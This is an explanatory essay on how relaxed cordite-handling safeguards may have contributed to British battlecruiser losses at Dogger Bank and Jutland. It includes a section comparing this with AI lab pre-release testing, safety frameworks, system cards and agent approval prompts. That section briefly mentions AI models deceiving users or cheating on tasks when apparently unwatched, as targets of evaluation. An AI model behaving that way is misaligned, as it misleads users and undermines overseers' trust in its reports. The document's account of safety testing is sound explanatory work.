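# Safeguards given up for speed: ammunition handling at Jutland and safety practice at AI labs

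## How charges reached a battlecruiser's guns, and how an AI model reaches its users

The Battle of Jutland, in 1916, was the only battle of the First World War in which the main British and German fleets met. Three British battlecruisers, large, fast warships with heavy guns, blew up during it, killing almost everyone aboard. One leading explanation, which historians still dispute, is that their crews had relaxed the safe handling of gun propellant in order to fire faster. The question of what to give up for speed also arises at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A safeguard here means any device, rule, test or approval step meant to prevent serious harm. Before asking whether anyone gave up a safeguard, it helps to know what the safeguards were and how much time each took.

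### The battle and the ships

The British and German fleets met in the North Sea on 31 May 1916 and fought into the next day. John Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, counts 151 British and 99 German warships. The German fleet retreated to its bases and the British still dominated the North Sea, but British losses were heavier, with 6,768 men killed and wounded against 3,058 Germans, and six major warships sunk against two. Three of the six British ships were the battlecruisers Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible. *Battleship Design and Anti Flash*, a page on a website about the battle, puts the deaths at 1,017 in Indefatigable and 2,292 in the other two battlecruisers. Together, these 3,309 men were 54% of the 6,094 British dead.

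A battlecruiser carried guns of battleship size on a hull designed for higher speed, and its designers sacrificed mainly armour for that speed. HMS Lion, the flagship of the British battlecruisers, could make 27 knots. Her side armour was at most 9 inches thick, compared with 12 on a battleship of the same years. The front plates of her turrets were about 9 inches thick, compared with nearly 11, according to the naval gunnery reference site NavWeaps. The maximum deck thickness was 2.5 inches in both types of ship. German designers devoted more of a battlecruiser's weight to armour, which made up 5,200 of Seydlitz's 24,600 tons, or 21%, compared with 3,900 of the British Queen Mary's 27,000 tons, or 14%.

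### From the magazine to the gun

British heavy guns fired their shells with cordite, a propellant pressed into cords and packed in silk bags. The charge for one shot from a 13.5-inch gun, the type in Lion and Queen Mary, weighed just under 300 lb. The older 12-inch guns of Invincible and Indefatigable took 258 lb. Men had to move these charges by hand for part of the way, so each charge came as four bags, called cartridges or quarter charges, of roughly 65 to 75 lb apiece. Because cordite is fairly hard to light, each cartridge had an igniter of fine black powder at its ends. Black powder lights very easily, which made the gun fire reliably but also made it easy for a stray flame to ignite the cartridge.

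The ammunition route had to guard against flash, which is burning gas from ignited propellant that can travel through openings and light other charges. *The Autobiography of Chief Gunner Alexander Grant* gives the best description of the lower part of the route. Grant was the warrant officer who took charge of Lion's ammunition in 1915.

A charge started in the magazine, the compartment deep in the ship where the crew stored cordite. The cartridges lay there in pairs in lidded cylindrical cases, which were the first barrier against fire. *Disaster in Harbour*, the naval historian William Schleihauf's study of a later magazine explosion, explains that these cases resisted flame. Once a man took the cartridges out, they had only silk around them until the breech of the gun closed.

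The next barrier was the magazine door, a watertight steel door with clips to hold it shut. It mattered most because the whole stock lay behind it, but it had to stand open whenever cartridges were passing through. On older ships, when navies still used gunpowder, the magazine crew passed cartridges out through a chute. Grant observed that the steel doors of his own day stood open because that chute had gone.

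The door led to the handing room, a circular space around the foot of the trunk, the vertical shaft that carried shells and charges up to the turret. The trunk turned with the guns while the magazine stayed still, so men had to carry each cartridge across the gap. They put the cartridges into one of two hoppers, from which the charge went into a hoisting cage. Distance gave some protection here, and so did a limit on how many cartridges lay about, if the crew kept to one. Flash doors, which were doors or flaps along the route meant to stop flash, could protect a hopper or a cage, but each had to open every time a cartridge went through. Whether crews removed them before Jutland is disputed.

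The cage then carried a shell and its charge up the trunk together. A shaft with a moving cage is hard to seal, and any flash that got into the trunk could travel straight to the handing room.

At the top, the cage reached the working chamber, directly below the guns in the gunhouse. In the 13.5-inch turrets, the cage tipped the shell and cartridges onto trays, and powered rammers pushed them into a second, smaller cage that rose to the gun. The 12-inch turrets had no trays, so the rammer moved everything straight from one cage to the other. NavWeaps notes that this was simpler but slower, since the main cage could not go down for the next round until the transfer was over. The trays saved time but added another place where a bare charge could sit. Any door between the working chamber and the gunhouse had to open for the loading cage on each trip.

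The breech, the thick steel block that closes the rear of the gun, came last. It stood open while the rammer pushed in the shell and then the cartridges. Once it was shut, the charge was inside the gun, the only container in the ship that could withstand its burning.

Even when everyone followed the drill, some cordite lay outside the magazine. If each of the two guns in a 13.5-inch turret had one charge in the hopper, one in the main cage, one on the tray and one in the loading cage, there would be eight charges, or a little over a ton of cordite in silk bags, in a line from the handing room to the guns.

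An account by Lion's gunnery officer, reproduced in Devon Heritage's *HMS Lion*, shows what flash does in such a line. At Jutland, a German shell broke through the roof of one of her turrets and killed or wounded most of the men in the upper part. A charge had slid out of an open breech, and some minutes later fire reached it. The fire spread to the charges in both loading cages and then down the trunk. Much of the flame escaped through the hole in the roof. The rest went into the handing room and the shell room, and along an escape shaft into a compartment of electricians and medical staff, and killed everyone there. Their clothes had not burned, and where men had shielded their eyes with their hands, the skin behind was not even discoloured, which suggests that the flame was brief. The magazine doors were shut by then, on the orders of the turret's officer, and the magazine did not explode.

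The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916 (ADM 1/8477/308)* blames the same chain for the three losses. It describes the charges in the handing room, trunk, working chamber and gunhouse as "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine". The report presents this as the generally accepted opinion, based on the deduction that flame must have reached the magazines because the ships had sunk before they took heavy punishment.

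### Sixteen cartridges a minute

The rate of fire determined how long the magazine door could stay shut. A turret had two guns, and a 13.5-inch gun could fire 1.5 to 2 rounds a minute. At the faster rate, the turret fired four rounds a minute, or one every 15 seconds. Each round needed four cartridges, so the men below had to pass out 16 cartridges a minute, or one every 3.75 seconds.

Guns in battle usually fired more slowly than that. NavWeaps quotes 1906 figures for the 12-inch gun from John Jellicoe, who later commanded the British fleet at Jutland. He gave two rounds a minute in gunlayers' tests, where crews competed under easy conditions, and one in battle practice. For the 13.5-inch ships, the historian Eric Grove, who edited Grant's memoir, gives the wartime standard as one salvo every 25 to 30 seconds once the guns had found the range. Ships commonly fired a salvo with one gun from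 each turret, and the third row below assumes this.

| Gun and rate of fire | Rounds per turret per minute | Cartridges per minute | Seconds per cartridge | Cordite per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5-inch, 2 rounds per gun per minute | 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 1,172 lb |
| 13.5-inch, 1.5 rounds per gun per minute | 3 | 12 | 5 | 879 lb |
| 13.5-inch, one gun per turret every 25–30 seconds | 2–2.4 | 8–9.6 | 6.25–7.5 | 586–703 lb |
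| 12-inch, gunlayers' test | 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 1,032 lb |
| 12-inch, battle practice | 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 516 lb |

The figure of one cartridge every 4 seconds assumes a single door. Grant writes that each turret in Lion had four magazines with a door to each, so at the top rate one cartridge would pass through each door every 15 seconds. His memoir is not quite consistent on this, since elsewhere he mentions "all four magazines" as if each of the ship's four turrets had one. At either rate, no crew could close a heavy door, fasten its clips, undo them and open it again between cartridges, so the door stayed open during steady firing.

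A crew could get round this by building up a stock in the handing room beforehand. Twenty charges there would feed a turret for five minutes at the top rate with the magazine shut. But that meant more than two and a half tons of cordite lying in silk bags at the foot of the trunk. To keep up that rate, the crew had to either leave the magazine door open or pile charges outside it, unless the ship had a device that could pass a cartridge through the wall without leaving a clear path for flame. The Navy developed and proved such a device, a small hatch called a flash-tight scuttle, only after Jutland.

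The rate of fire also depended on more than the cordite supply. Lion and her sister ship Princess Royal each had only two hydraulic pumps to push the guns of all four turrets back into firing position. In an earlier battle, fought at long range with the barrels raised high, the battlecruisers needed 11 seconds for that movement alone, and gun crews began lowering the barrels before reloading. Working faster in the magazine could not shorten this delay. Grant later timed his own men under stricter rules and found that they still supplied charges faster than the guns could fire them.

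### Why a cordite fire can become an explosion

Cordite contains its own oxygen, so shutting a burning charge in a compartment doesn't smother it. Wood and coal burn only as fast as air can reach them, and in a sealed room the fire soon goes out. The War Office's *Text Book of Explosives Used in the Service* (1938) treats this as the basic difference between explosives and ordinary fuels, because an explosion needs no outside material and can happen in the tightest confinement.

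Confinement makes a cordite fire worse. The standard British cordite of 1916, called MD, was 65% guncotton (cotton treated with nitric and sulphuric acid), 30% nitroglycerine and 5% petroleum jelly, and it turned into hot gas as it burned. Propellants of this family burn faster under higher pressure, according to the hobbyist history site Naval Gazing (2020), and guns depend on this effect. In the open, the gas drifts off, so the pressure hardly rises and a bag of cordite burns fiercely without bursting anything. In a closed space, the gas raises the pressure, which makes the cordite burn faster and produce gas more quickly.

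Engineers describe the effect with a simple formula, r = aPⁿ, where r is the speed at which the burning surface eats into the propellant, P is the pressure, and a and n are constants for the material. For most gun propellants n is a little below 1. If the compartment has a vent, the pressure settles where gas escapes as quickly as the fire makes it. With a burning surface S and a vent of area A, the balance in an idealised chamber comes out as

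P ∝ (S/A)^(1/(1−n))

Doubling the burning surface multiplies the pressure by 4 if n is 0.5, and by 32 if n is 0.8. A steel bulkhead gives way long before the pressure reaches this balance, and the formula is only a rough guide to a ship's magazine. But it shows why the amount of cordite alight at once matters so much, and why a vent that is adequate for a small fire can be useless against one a few times larger.

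British magazines had vents, and crews left the lids of the cordite cases in a "weakened" position so that they would blow off before the contents could explode. In flash trials aboard the old battleship Vengeance in 1917 and 1918, the Navy found that a fire in a single case would not necessarily blow up the magazine. In July 1917 the battleship Vanguard exploded at anchor, killing 804 men. Witnesses saw flames before the first explosion, and Schleihauf concludes that the flames came through the vents, which could not deal with a fire in a large quantity of cordite.

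Nobody had established this before the war. According to Naval Gazing, none of the earlier British tests of cordite used a reasonable quantity in a confined space. Officers who had seen small amounts of cordite burn had some reason to think it was much safer than gunpowder, which was true in ordinary handling.

Cordite also became less stable with age. Acid left over from manufacture slowly broke down the cotton fibres, and the heat this released sped up the breakdown. In a bad batch, the process could start a fire without enemy action. A postwar study found that MD also tended to form a very unstable dust. German propellant had a better record. In 1942 more than 23 tons of it burned in a magazine of the battleship Gneisenau, and the gas lifted a 750-ton turret by at least 50 centimetres, but there was no explosion. That propellant was a later recipe than the one German ships carried at Jutland,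 so the evidence is only suggestive. Brooks does attribute the lopsided losses in 1916 partly to the greater tendency of cordite fires to become magazine explosions.

### From a trained model to its users

To make the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots, a lab's computers spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is a set of files, and the lab could in principle offer the model to the public the same day. Each safeguard before release therefore requires somebody to do some work or make a decision. Labs seldom publish how long these steps took for a particular model, so the times here are rough.

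The main work is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on a task when nobody seems to be watching. A set of written questions with automatic marking takes hours. Long practical tasks take days, because one attempt may run for hours and testers need many attempts. Red-teaming, in which experts try by hand to provoke harmful behaviour, usually takes days or weeks. A controlled trial comparing people with and without the model's help can take months.

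Extra testing time helps establish why a model failed at a dangerous task. A success settles quickly whether the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few tries, and ruling that out is slow. A short round of testing can still catch an obvious danger, but it gives much weaker grounds for saying that there is none. Labs also often keep training a model while the tests are running. If the released version differs from the tested one, somebody has to repeat the tests or argue that the change was too small to matter.

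Labs also let outsiders test some models before release. These testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Outside testers may bring knowledge the lab lacks, and they don't have a product to launch. But the lab controls their access, which may last a few days or several weeks. Their work can run alongside the lab's own tests, so it delays a release only if the lab waits for the results.

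The results then go to the people who decide on release, and a safety framework is supposed to guide them. This is a written policy on which dangers call for which safeguards, and the lab that writes it can also change it. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The policies differ in detail, but in each one the lab describes a level of ability that would be dangerous and commits to having certain protections in place before it releases a model that reaches that level. If a model is well below that level, review may take a few days. If it reaches the level, the lab may need filters that block dangerous requests, or better defences against theft of the model's files, and building those can take months if nobody started early.

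The lab normally publishes a system card, also called a model card, with the model. This safety report describes which evaluations the lab ran, the results, and why the lab judged the model fit for release. The longest cards run to hundreds of pages. Staff can write much of a card during testing, so it may add only a few days to the release schedule, or it may add a few weeks. The card lets people outside the lab see what the lab tested and object, but it doesn't block harmful actions by the model.

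Another safeguard applies after release, when a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. If someone asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. An approval prompt pauses this loop so that a person can allow or refuse an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a message, before it is carried out.

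Each prompt takes a few seconds to answer if someone is at the screen. If an agent takes 200 actions and each needs ten seconds of human attention, the user spends 33 minutes answering prompts. If the user has gone home, one prompt can hold up the work until morning. The user bears these delays, not the lab, and they recur with every task. Many tools therefore let users approve whole classes of action in advance, or confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer where a mistake can do less damage.

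## Dogger Bank, January 1915: what each fleet was warned of and what it concluded

At Dogger Bank, sixteen months before Jutland, a British shell started a propellant fire in the German battlecruiser Seydlitz that burned out two of her turrets and killed about 160 men. The Germans got the ship home and studied the damage, while the British, who had seen three German battlecruisers escape, studied their own shooting.

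### The battle

On the evening of 23 January 1915, Rear-Admiral Franz Hipper left harbour with the battlecruisers Seydlitz, Moltke and Derfflinger and the slower armoured cruiser Blücher. He hoped to destroy British light forces around the Dogger Bank, a shallow stretch of the North Sea. British codebreakers had read the German signals, and at daybreak Hipper ran into a much stronger force under Vice-Admiral David Beatty. Beatty listed his battlecruisers as Lion, Tiger, Princess Royal, New Zealand and Indomitable (World War 1 Naval Combat, *Battle of Dogger Bank Original Despatch*, 1915).

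Hipper turned for home and the British chased him. Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the German fleet at Jutland, describes the action in his memoir, *Germany's High Sea Fleet in the World War*, which WTJ reproduces. The British ships opened fire at about 20 kilometres, and their higher speed let them choose the range. After a long exchange, German shells crippled Lion, Beatty's flagship, and she fell behind. Because of confused signals, the other British ships then went after the already damaged Blücher and sank her, while the three German battlecruisers got away. Scheer thought the British had scored rather few hits for five ships with 40 heavy guns.

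### The fire in Seydlitz

At 9.43 a.m. British time, a 13.5-inch shell, apparently from Lion, hit Seydlitz's aftermost barbette, the fixed armoured cylinder that surrounds the machinery below a turret. According to Weapons and Warfare's *SMS Seydlitz 1915*, the shell burst against the armour, and investigators found no piece of it inside. But it knocked a red-hot lump of the barbette into the working chamber, where the lump set fire to the charges.

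The flames went up to the guns and down through the hoists to the handling room. The men there tried to escape into the handling room of the next turret forward, through a pair of doors that the crew usually kept shut. The fire followed them through the open doors and burned out that turret too. Ernst König, who was loading one of its guns, heard a crash and then a hissing before flames came up through the hole in the floor. He dropped out of the turret and survived.

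All this took seconds. Sixty-two charges burned, and the flames rose as high as the masts. Weapons and Warfare puts the weight of propellant at 6,000 kg, while Naval Gazing's *There Seems To Be Something Wrong With Our Bloody Ships Today* (2018) gives 14,332 lb, or about 6,500 kg. The higher figure works out at 231 lb a charge, so it may be the number of charges multiplied by the weight of one. Both figures are roughly six times the 2,344 lb that burned in Lion's turret at Jutland.

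The number of dead is less certain. Weapons and Warfare gives 165. *A Brief History of the Battle of Skagerrak, May 31-June 1, 1916* (Krámli and Kiss, 2026) gives 159 (Skagerrak is the German name for Jutland). *Battleship Design and Anti Flash* gives 120, and Seydlitz's captain, Moritz von Egidy, later spoke of 190. The first two accounts are the most detailed and differ by only six, so about 160 is a reasonable figure.

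When the crews of the two turrets stopped answering, the gunnery officer, Richard Foerster, concluded that propellant was burning in the turrets and ordered the magazines flooded. Then he looked aft and saw the flames. He thought the ship would blow up within seconds, so he also ordered rapid fire, hoping to do some damage first. The smoke was too thick for a torch, but the pump master, Wilhelm Heidkamp, reached the flooding valves because he remembered their location from the ship's construction. The valve wheels were red-hot. He turned the first and started on the second, burning his hands to the bone, and another man finished the job.

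The flooding kept the fire from the remaining ammunition, but some six tons of propellant had already burned in the first few seconds, before anyone had opened a valve. Krámli and Kiss think the ship survived those seconds because of the propellant itself. Shortly before the war, the Germans had introduced RP C/12, which had a better stabiliser and burned fairly slowly, so the pressure was less likely to rise out of control. A German charge also came in two parts, and only the smaller one, the fore charge, was in a silk bag. The larger main charge had a thick brass case. Krámli and Kiss believe British cordite in the same fire would probably have destroyed the ship.

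They are probably right, although nobody tried the experiment. The fire in Seydlitz involved far more propellant than any peacetime trial, and it shows that tons of this propellant could burn inside a ship without destroying her. It doesn't show that the propellant was harmless. Flash carried the fire through both turrets, so the Naval Historical Society of Australia can't be right that RP C/12 would burn but never flash. The old German battleship Pommern also blew up at Jutland after a torpedo set off a magazine, killing everyone aboard.

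### What the Germans changed

Egidy recalled that the inquiry found his crew had followed the regulations throughout. He told his gunnery officer that if following the regulations could kill 190 men and nearly destroy the ship, something had to be wrong with the regulations.

Weapons and Warfare's *Conclusions after the Dogger Bank Battle* sets out the findings signed by the fleet commander, Admiral Friedrich von Ingenohl. The most useful evidence came from the metal tins that held the charges. The main charges outside their tins had burned, while those inside had not, even where the heat had partly melted the zinc. Fore charges had burned if they were out of their tins or if the lids were open. The investigators presumed that the crew had loosened the screw fasteners before the battle, a time-saving step similar to the early opening of cases for which historians criticise British crews.

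The report recommended that crews open a tin only when they needed the charge, keep a cover on each main charge until loading, and stop ready charges from piling up in the turrets. Hoists were to have doors that closed automatically after the cage passed. The doors between neighbouring turrets' ammunition rooms were to be padlocked. The turret officer would hold the key and could order the doors opened only after his turret had fired all its ammunition. Under this rule, men could no longer escape by the route the fire had taken into the second turret.

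Sources disagree about how many of the recommendations the German fleet carried out before Jutland. Weapons and Warfare says the Germans acted on most of them but doesn't specify which. *Battleship Design and Anti Flash* says they immediately limited the propellant in the turrets and redesigned the doors, but gives no source. NavWeaps repeats the common view that the changes saved German lives at Jutland.

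Krámli and Kiss reject the claim about the doors. They write that only one battlecruiser, Lützow, had some of her hatches altered, and that Seydlitz had none. They add that most German turrets were not flashproof by the British standards of the time. The Germans did change the handling rules, allowing fewer charges between the magazine and the guns. Naval Gazing likewise calls German safety features at Jutland "no better than the British".

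At Jutland, a British shell pierced the barbette of one of the two Seydlitz turrets that had burned in 1915. Weapons and Warfare's *Seydlitz, heavily damaged during the battle of Jutland* includes Foerster's recollection of the hit. He received the same telephone report as at Dogger Bank, that the turret wasn't answering and smoke was coming through its speaking tube, and he ordered the magazine flooded almost without thinking. This time only two fore charges and two main charges burned, compared with 62 complete charges at Dogger Bank, and the fire didn't reach the next turret. It still killed 64 men in the turret that was hit, and three of the six who escaped died later. In Derfflinger, fires burned out two turrets, and seven of the 149 men in them survived.

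| Ship and battle | Turrets burned out | What the accounts record |
|---|---|---|
| Seydlitz, Dogger Bank | 2 | 62 charges burned; about 160 dead |
| Seydlitz, Jutland | 1 | 2 fore and 2 main charges burned; 67 dead |
| Derfflinger, Jutland | 2 | 7 survivors from 149 men |

The evidence that the German fleet adopted new handling rules is fairly strong. Krámli and Kiss accept it even though they dispute the popular story, and Scheer writes that the fleet applied a lesson about "reserve ammunition" in later actions. The fall from 62 charges to two also fits, although no two hits are alike. The evidence that the fleet also redesigned its doors is weak. It rests largely on a recommendation, and fitting doors to a fleet at war is much harder than recommending them. Krámli and Kiss are not always careful (one passage confuses Dogger Bank with the German sortie of May 1916), but they specify which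 ships changed, which their opponents don't. The propellant and its brass cases can explain why Seydlitz survived in January 1915, whereas reforms made afterwards cannot, and the German ships still had both the propellant and the cases at Jutland.

### What the British changed

No British ship at Dogger Bank suffered a fire like the one in Seydlitz, but Lion's crew flooded a magazine by mistake. According to Naval Gazing, the naval historian John Campbell claimed that the British then required confirmation of flooding orders to avoid a repeat. The battle left the Germans readier to flood a magazine and, if Campbell is right, the British slower to do so.

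Beatty cared most about the three battlecruisers that had escaped. According to Naval Gazing, he blamed their escape on slow British fire. He expected ships that opened fire early and fired quickly to score early hits and disrupt the German gunners' aim. The idea had some merit. Shells that fall short throw up tall columns of spray, which block the view from the target and distract its crew. British officers also had reports from the Russo-Japanese War, where the Japanese fleet fired much faster in its great victory at Tsushima in 1905 than in an indecisive battle the year before.

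The plan required more ammunition because long-range fire is inaccurate and takes more shells for each hit, and the British did not greatly trust their equipment for aiming at such distances. Naval Gazing argues that this is why ships began to pack extra cordite into handling rooms and other spaces that were supposed to keep flash away from the magazine. It gives Beatty's reasoning but quotes no order from him. What the crews did with the cordite and the flash doors is disputed.

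Some of the written orders of John Jellicoe, who commanded the whole Grand Fleet, survive in quotation and are more cautious. Jutland 1916, a website about the battle, quotes an addendum of 31 August 1914 to his Grand Fleet Battle Orders. On a clear day, ships with 13.5-inch guns were to open "deliberate" fire at 15,000 yards and ships with 12-inch guns at 13,000, unless the enemy fired sooner. They were not to use rapid fire beyond 10,000 yards. In December 1915, Jellicoe wrote that he did not want to come much closer than 14,000 yards at first, because of the danger from torpedoes. If the older limit still applied, his ships would have fired slowly for the first part of any battle. These passages cover range and timing but not how crews should handle cordite.

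Interest in rapid fire may also predate Dogger Bank. The historian Jon Sumida argues that from about 1912 Jellicoe planned to close to 10,000 yards, fire as fast as possible for about five minutes, and turn away before German torpedoes could arrive. A turret crew preparing for such a burst would have had reason to stack the 20 charges it needed outside the magazine beforehand. Another historian, Matthew Seligmann, calls the evidence for this plan questionable. Jellicoe's battle orders never mentioned it, which Sumida attributes to secrecy.

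By late 1915, Jellicoe was worried about the push for speed and told Beatty that it was "being carried to excess", according to *Gunnery Performance* on the Jutland 1916 site. *Gunnery Performance* interprets this as a fear that crews would compromise the flash doors, which would mean that the commander-in-chief foresaw the danger six months before Jutland. The quotation isn't good evidence that he knew what was happening in the battlecruisers' handing rooms, because it mentions neither doors nor cordite, and an admiral could object to hurried firing simply because it wastes shells.

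In 1915 he did order ships to limit the cordite charges kept at their secondary guns, the smaller weapons along a battleship's sides. He accepted a smaller ready supply at those guns in exchange for safety, which suggests that he cared about the risk of fire. That makes it harder to explain why he didn't act on loose cordite in the heavy turrets. He may have thought that their hoists and doors already protected them.

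### Kent, Bulwark and the cordite tests

A fire at a smaller gun of this kind had given the Navy a warning before Dogger Bank. At the Battle of the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914, a German shell burst beside one of the 6-inch guns of the cruiser HMS Kent and lit some cordite charges. A flash of flame went down the hoist into the passage from which the crew supplied the guns. Sergeant Charles Mayes of the Royal Marines threw a charge clear, then flooded the compartment with a fire hose.

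Mayes received the Conspicuous Gallantry Medal, and the London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed the citation in March 1915. According to the citation, the fire might have led to the loss of the ship. So anyone in the fleet could read, more than a year before Jutland, that flash could travel down a hoist and endanger a whole ship. But they would have read it as a story about a brave man, and it didn't require anyone to change a drill.

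On 26 November 1914, two weeks before that battle, the battleship HMS Bulwark had blown up while moored off Sheerness, killing more than 700 men. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Navy, told Parliament the same day. The Western Front Association's *The loss of HMS Bulwark* summarises the court of enquiry, which found that the crew had stored shells and other ammunition in the corridors between the magazines. A faulty shell, or cordite that had overheated next to a boiler-room bulkhead, could have started a chain reaction. The court reported to the Navy's leadership, but it is not known whether gunnery officers at sea ever read its findings.

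The Bulwark findings resemble the later complaint about the battlecruisers, since ammunition outside the magazine had apparently linked one store to the next. But no enemy shell or turret fire was involved, and overheated cordite suggested a fault in storage. Investigators also suspected unstable cordite in the loss of the cruiser HMS Natal, which exploded in harbour in December 1915. An officer who knew about both ships could sensibly have asked for fresher cordite and cooler magazines without thinking about flash in a turret.

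Tests could have connected these warnings, but before the war nobody had tested a reasonable quantity of cordite in confinement. Naval Gazing adds that the Navy ignored some worrying results from the tests it did run. This matters because it would mean the Navy disregarded evidence rather than lacked it. Naval Gazing doesn't describe those results, so it is hard to say how strong the warning was.

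In April 1917, more than ten months after Jutland, the US admiral William Sims wrote from London that experiments on turret explosions in an old battleship, presumably the Vengeance trials, were still going on (*Rear Admiral William S. Sims to Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels*). He also passed on a report that the Germans kept the cages empty at the top of their lower hoists, so by then the British had at least some information about German precautions.

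### Known to whom?

The British had several chances to learn about the fire in Seydlitz before Jutland, and files show that they collected material on Dogger Bank. The National Archives' *Remarks on action of the 24 January 1915* includes a memorandum of 3 February 1915 based on information from Blücher's survivors, and a translation of the German official account. Beatty also had such a translation, along with information from prisoners, in Royal Museums Greenwich's *File containing papers entitled 'Miscellaneous'*. That file is dated January 1915 to 17 May 1916, two weeks before Jutland.

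These files are limited evidence, because the catalogues list the papers only by title, and the titles don't show whether any of them mentioned flash. Blücher's men could have described a fire in their own ship, since Scheer records one amidships, apparently in a large ammunition room, but they couldn't have known how the flames had moved inside Seydlitz. Only Germans knew that, and they had little reason to publish it in wartime.

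The Royal Navy knew that flame could travel along the ammunition route. It had put cordite in lidded cases, fitted doors along the route and written rules for the magazines. Gunners such as Grant had learned those rules as part of their trade. The Navy had also seen what happened when flame got into a hoist in action, aboard Kent. If crews did set the rules aside, they gave up protection against a danger the Navy had already recognised.

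But the Navy had no test showing that a turret fire could make a magazine explode and sink the ship within moments. Officers who believed that cordite would burn fiercely but not explode could see a broken rule as a risk only to one turret's crew. After Jutland, the private Navy report on Indefatigable in the National Archives called its explanation, the open line of charges, "now the generally accepted opinion", which suggests that it had not been the accepted opinion before the battle. Flash can therefore fairly be called a known hazard, but before Jutland the British had not established how a large quantity of their own cordite would behave in a closed magazine.

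## HMS Lion: what Alexander Grant found, changed and tested

In June 1915, five months after Dogger Bank, Alexander Grant joined Beatty's flagship, Lion, as chief gunner. He found many of the faults that critics later blamed for the losses at Jutland, wrote rules against them and timed his men to see whether the rules slowed the guns. His memoir, printed in Eric Grove's chapter of *The Naval Miscellany VII*, is the most direct evidence on whether handling cordite safely reduced a battlecruiser's rate of fire.

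### The state of the magazines

Grant was 43 and had been a gunner or chief gunner for nearly twenty years. The Navy had sent him to troubled ships before, including a battleship that had gone through three gunners in a year. Lion's captain, Ernle Chatfield, knew him from the Navy's gunnery school, and Grove suspects that Chatfield arranged the appointment. The day before Grant arrived, a court martial had dismissed his predecessor from the ship. Grant never asked what the charge was, but he thought it concerned the ammunition.

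The gunnery officer, Gerald Longhurst, assured Grant that the cordite had been a problem but was now in order. Grant checked and found that it was not. Factories made cordite in numbered lots. Shore laboratories tested samples, and if one failed, the Navy destroyed the whole lot. Each case therefore carried its lot number in three places, and both cartridges inside carried it too. In a large share of Lion's cases, all five numbers were different. If one lot had started to break down, nobody could have been sure of finding all of it.

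Sorting the cartridges on board was too dangerous, and Longhurst didn't want Grant to "make a noise about it". So Grant went to the ammunition depot and agreed with the official in charge that the depot would replace all of Lion's cordite. The official reason would be that she carried 34 lots instead of 15, and nobody would mention the embarrassing muddle. Two days later the crew made the exchange in four hours. By Grant's figures, each turret had 200 charges, so the men took out about 105 tons of cordite and loaded the same amount.

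Other habits were just as slack. One day Grant saw from an indicator that a turret magazine was open. The sentry had given the key to a stoker, and had no orders against giving it to anyone who asked. Inside, Grant found two stokers greasing valves in hobnailed boots, with matches in their pockets and cigarettes behind their ears. He threw them out. The senior engineer officer complained that Grant was interfering with his men, but the sentry's orders soon changed.

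Grant made his most serious discovery when he asked officers and men how they had supplied the turrets at Dogger Bank and in an earlier action off Heligoland. The magazine crews had taken the lids off nearly all the cases, piled charges in the handing room and filled the narrow passages inside the magazines with more. If that is right, most of the 26 tons of cordite below each turret had lost its first protection against fire. Naval Gazing states that crews removed most of the flash doors, but Grant's memoir doesn't mention anyone removing them.

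### Why the crews had relaxed

Grant believed standards had declined throughout the Navy, and he gave two reasons. The first was that cordite was much safer to handle than gunpowder, so men worried about it less. The second, to which he gave more weight, was that the magazines had changed. Gunpowder magazines had wooden linings and copper nails, because iron might strike a spark, and nobody went in without special shoes. Cordite magazines had steel decks, steel doors and electric lights, which Grant thought gave officers and men "a feeling of false security". Shore magazines, which held the same explosives, still kept the old rules.

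Neither reason has anything to do with speed. Grant wrote that the Navy had relaxed its precautions "unconsciously", and letting a stoker wear boots did not make anyone fire faster. He mentions speed only when he discusses the open cases and the piles of charges, where he describes crews "determined that the guns should not have to wait for cordite". So the men seem to have lost their fear of cordite before the wish for speed changed how they handled it. A crew that still thought of cordite as gunpowder would hardly have stacked it in a passage, however keen they were to shoot.

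Grant saw the piles as a danger to the whole ship, but the threat he describes differs a little from the one at Jutland. At long range, shells came down steeply onto Lion's thin decks, so he expected that one might get deep into the ship before it burst. He doesn't say he foresaw a turret fire sending flash down the trunk, though his precautions would help against both.

### Six rules and a timed trial

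Grant proposed these rules to Longhurst for supplying the turrets:

1. Use only one magazine during action.
2. Keep no more than one full charge in the handing room.
3. Take charges out of their cases only as they are needed.
4. Wear no boots or shoes.
5. Close the magazine door and fasten its clips during any lull.
6. Flood a magazine only on the order of a responsible officer.

Grove thinks the limit in the second rule did not include the charges in the two hoppers. Even so, the first three rules could plausibly have slowed the guns. If each turret had four magazine doors, as Grant writes, the first rule sent every cartridge through one of them, quadrupling the traffic at that door. The second and third rules removed the stock that could keep the guns firing if someone below dropped a cartridge or struggled with a lid. The other three rules did not slow the guns while they were firing steadily.

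Longhurst consulted the officers in charge of the turrets, who all opposed the changes because they expected delay. One was Major Francis Harvey of the Royal Marines, who commanded Q turret in the middle of the ship. According to Grove, the Marines were notorious for going to extremes to raise their rate of fire. Grant answered the officers, "Give me the magazine crews to train and test the time."

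Grant reports that under the new rules the men supplied charges faster than the guns could take them. Chatfield came down to watch and approved the whole scheme. Some people still thought it old-fashioned to make men take off their boots, so after an exercise Grant had the magazine deck swept and the sweepings laid in a trail on the upper deck. When someone lit one end, the whole trail went up in smoke. Black powder had leaked from the igniters sewn into the cartridges, and the men had been walking on it.

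The trial is good evidence that the turret officers were wrong about Lion. The old method may have been faster still, but once charges reach the hoist sooner than the guns can use them, more speed in the magazine only makes the pile bigger. The result is also plausible, since the usual wartime rate of fire left more than six seconds for each cartridge, even through a single door.

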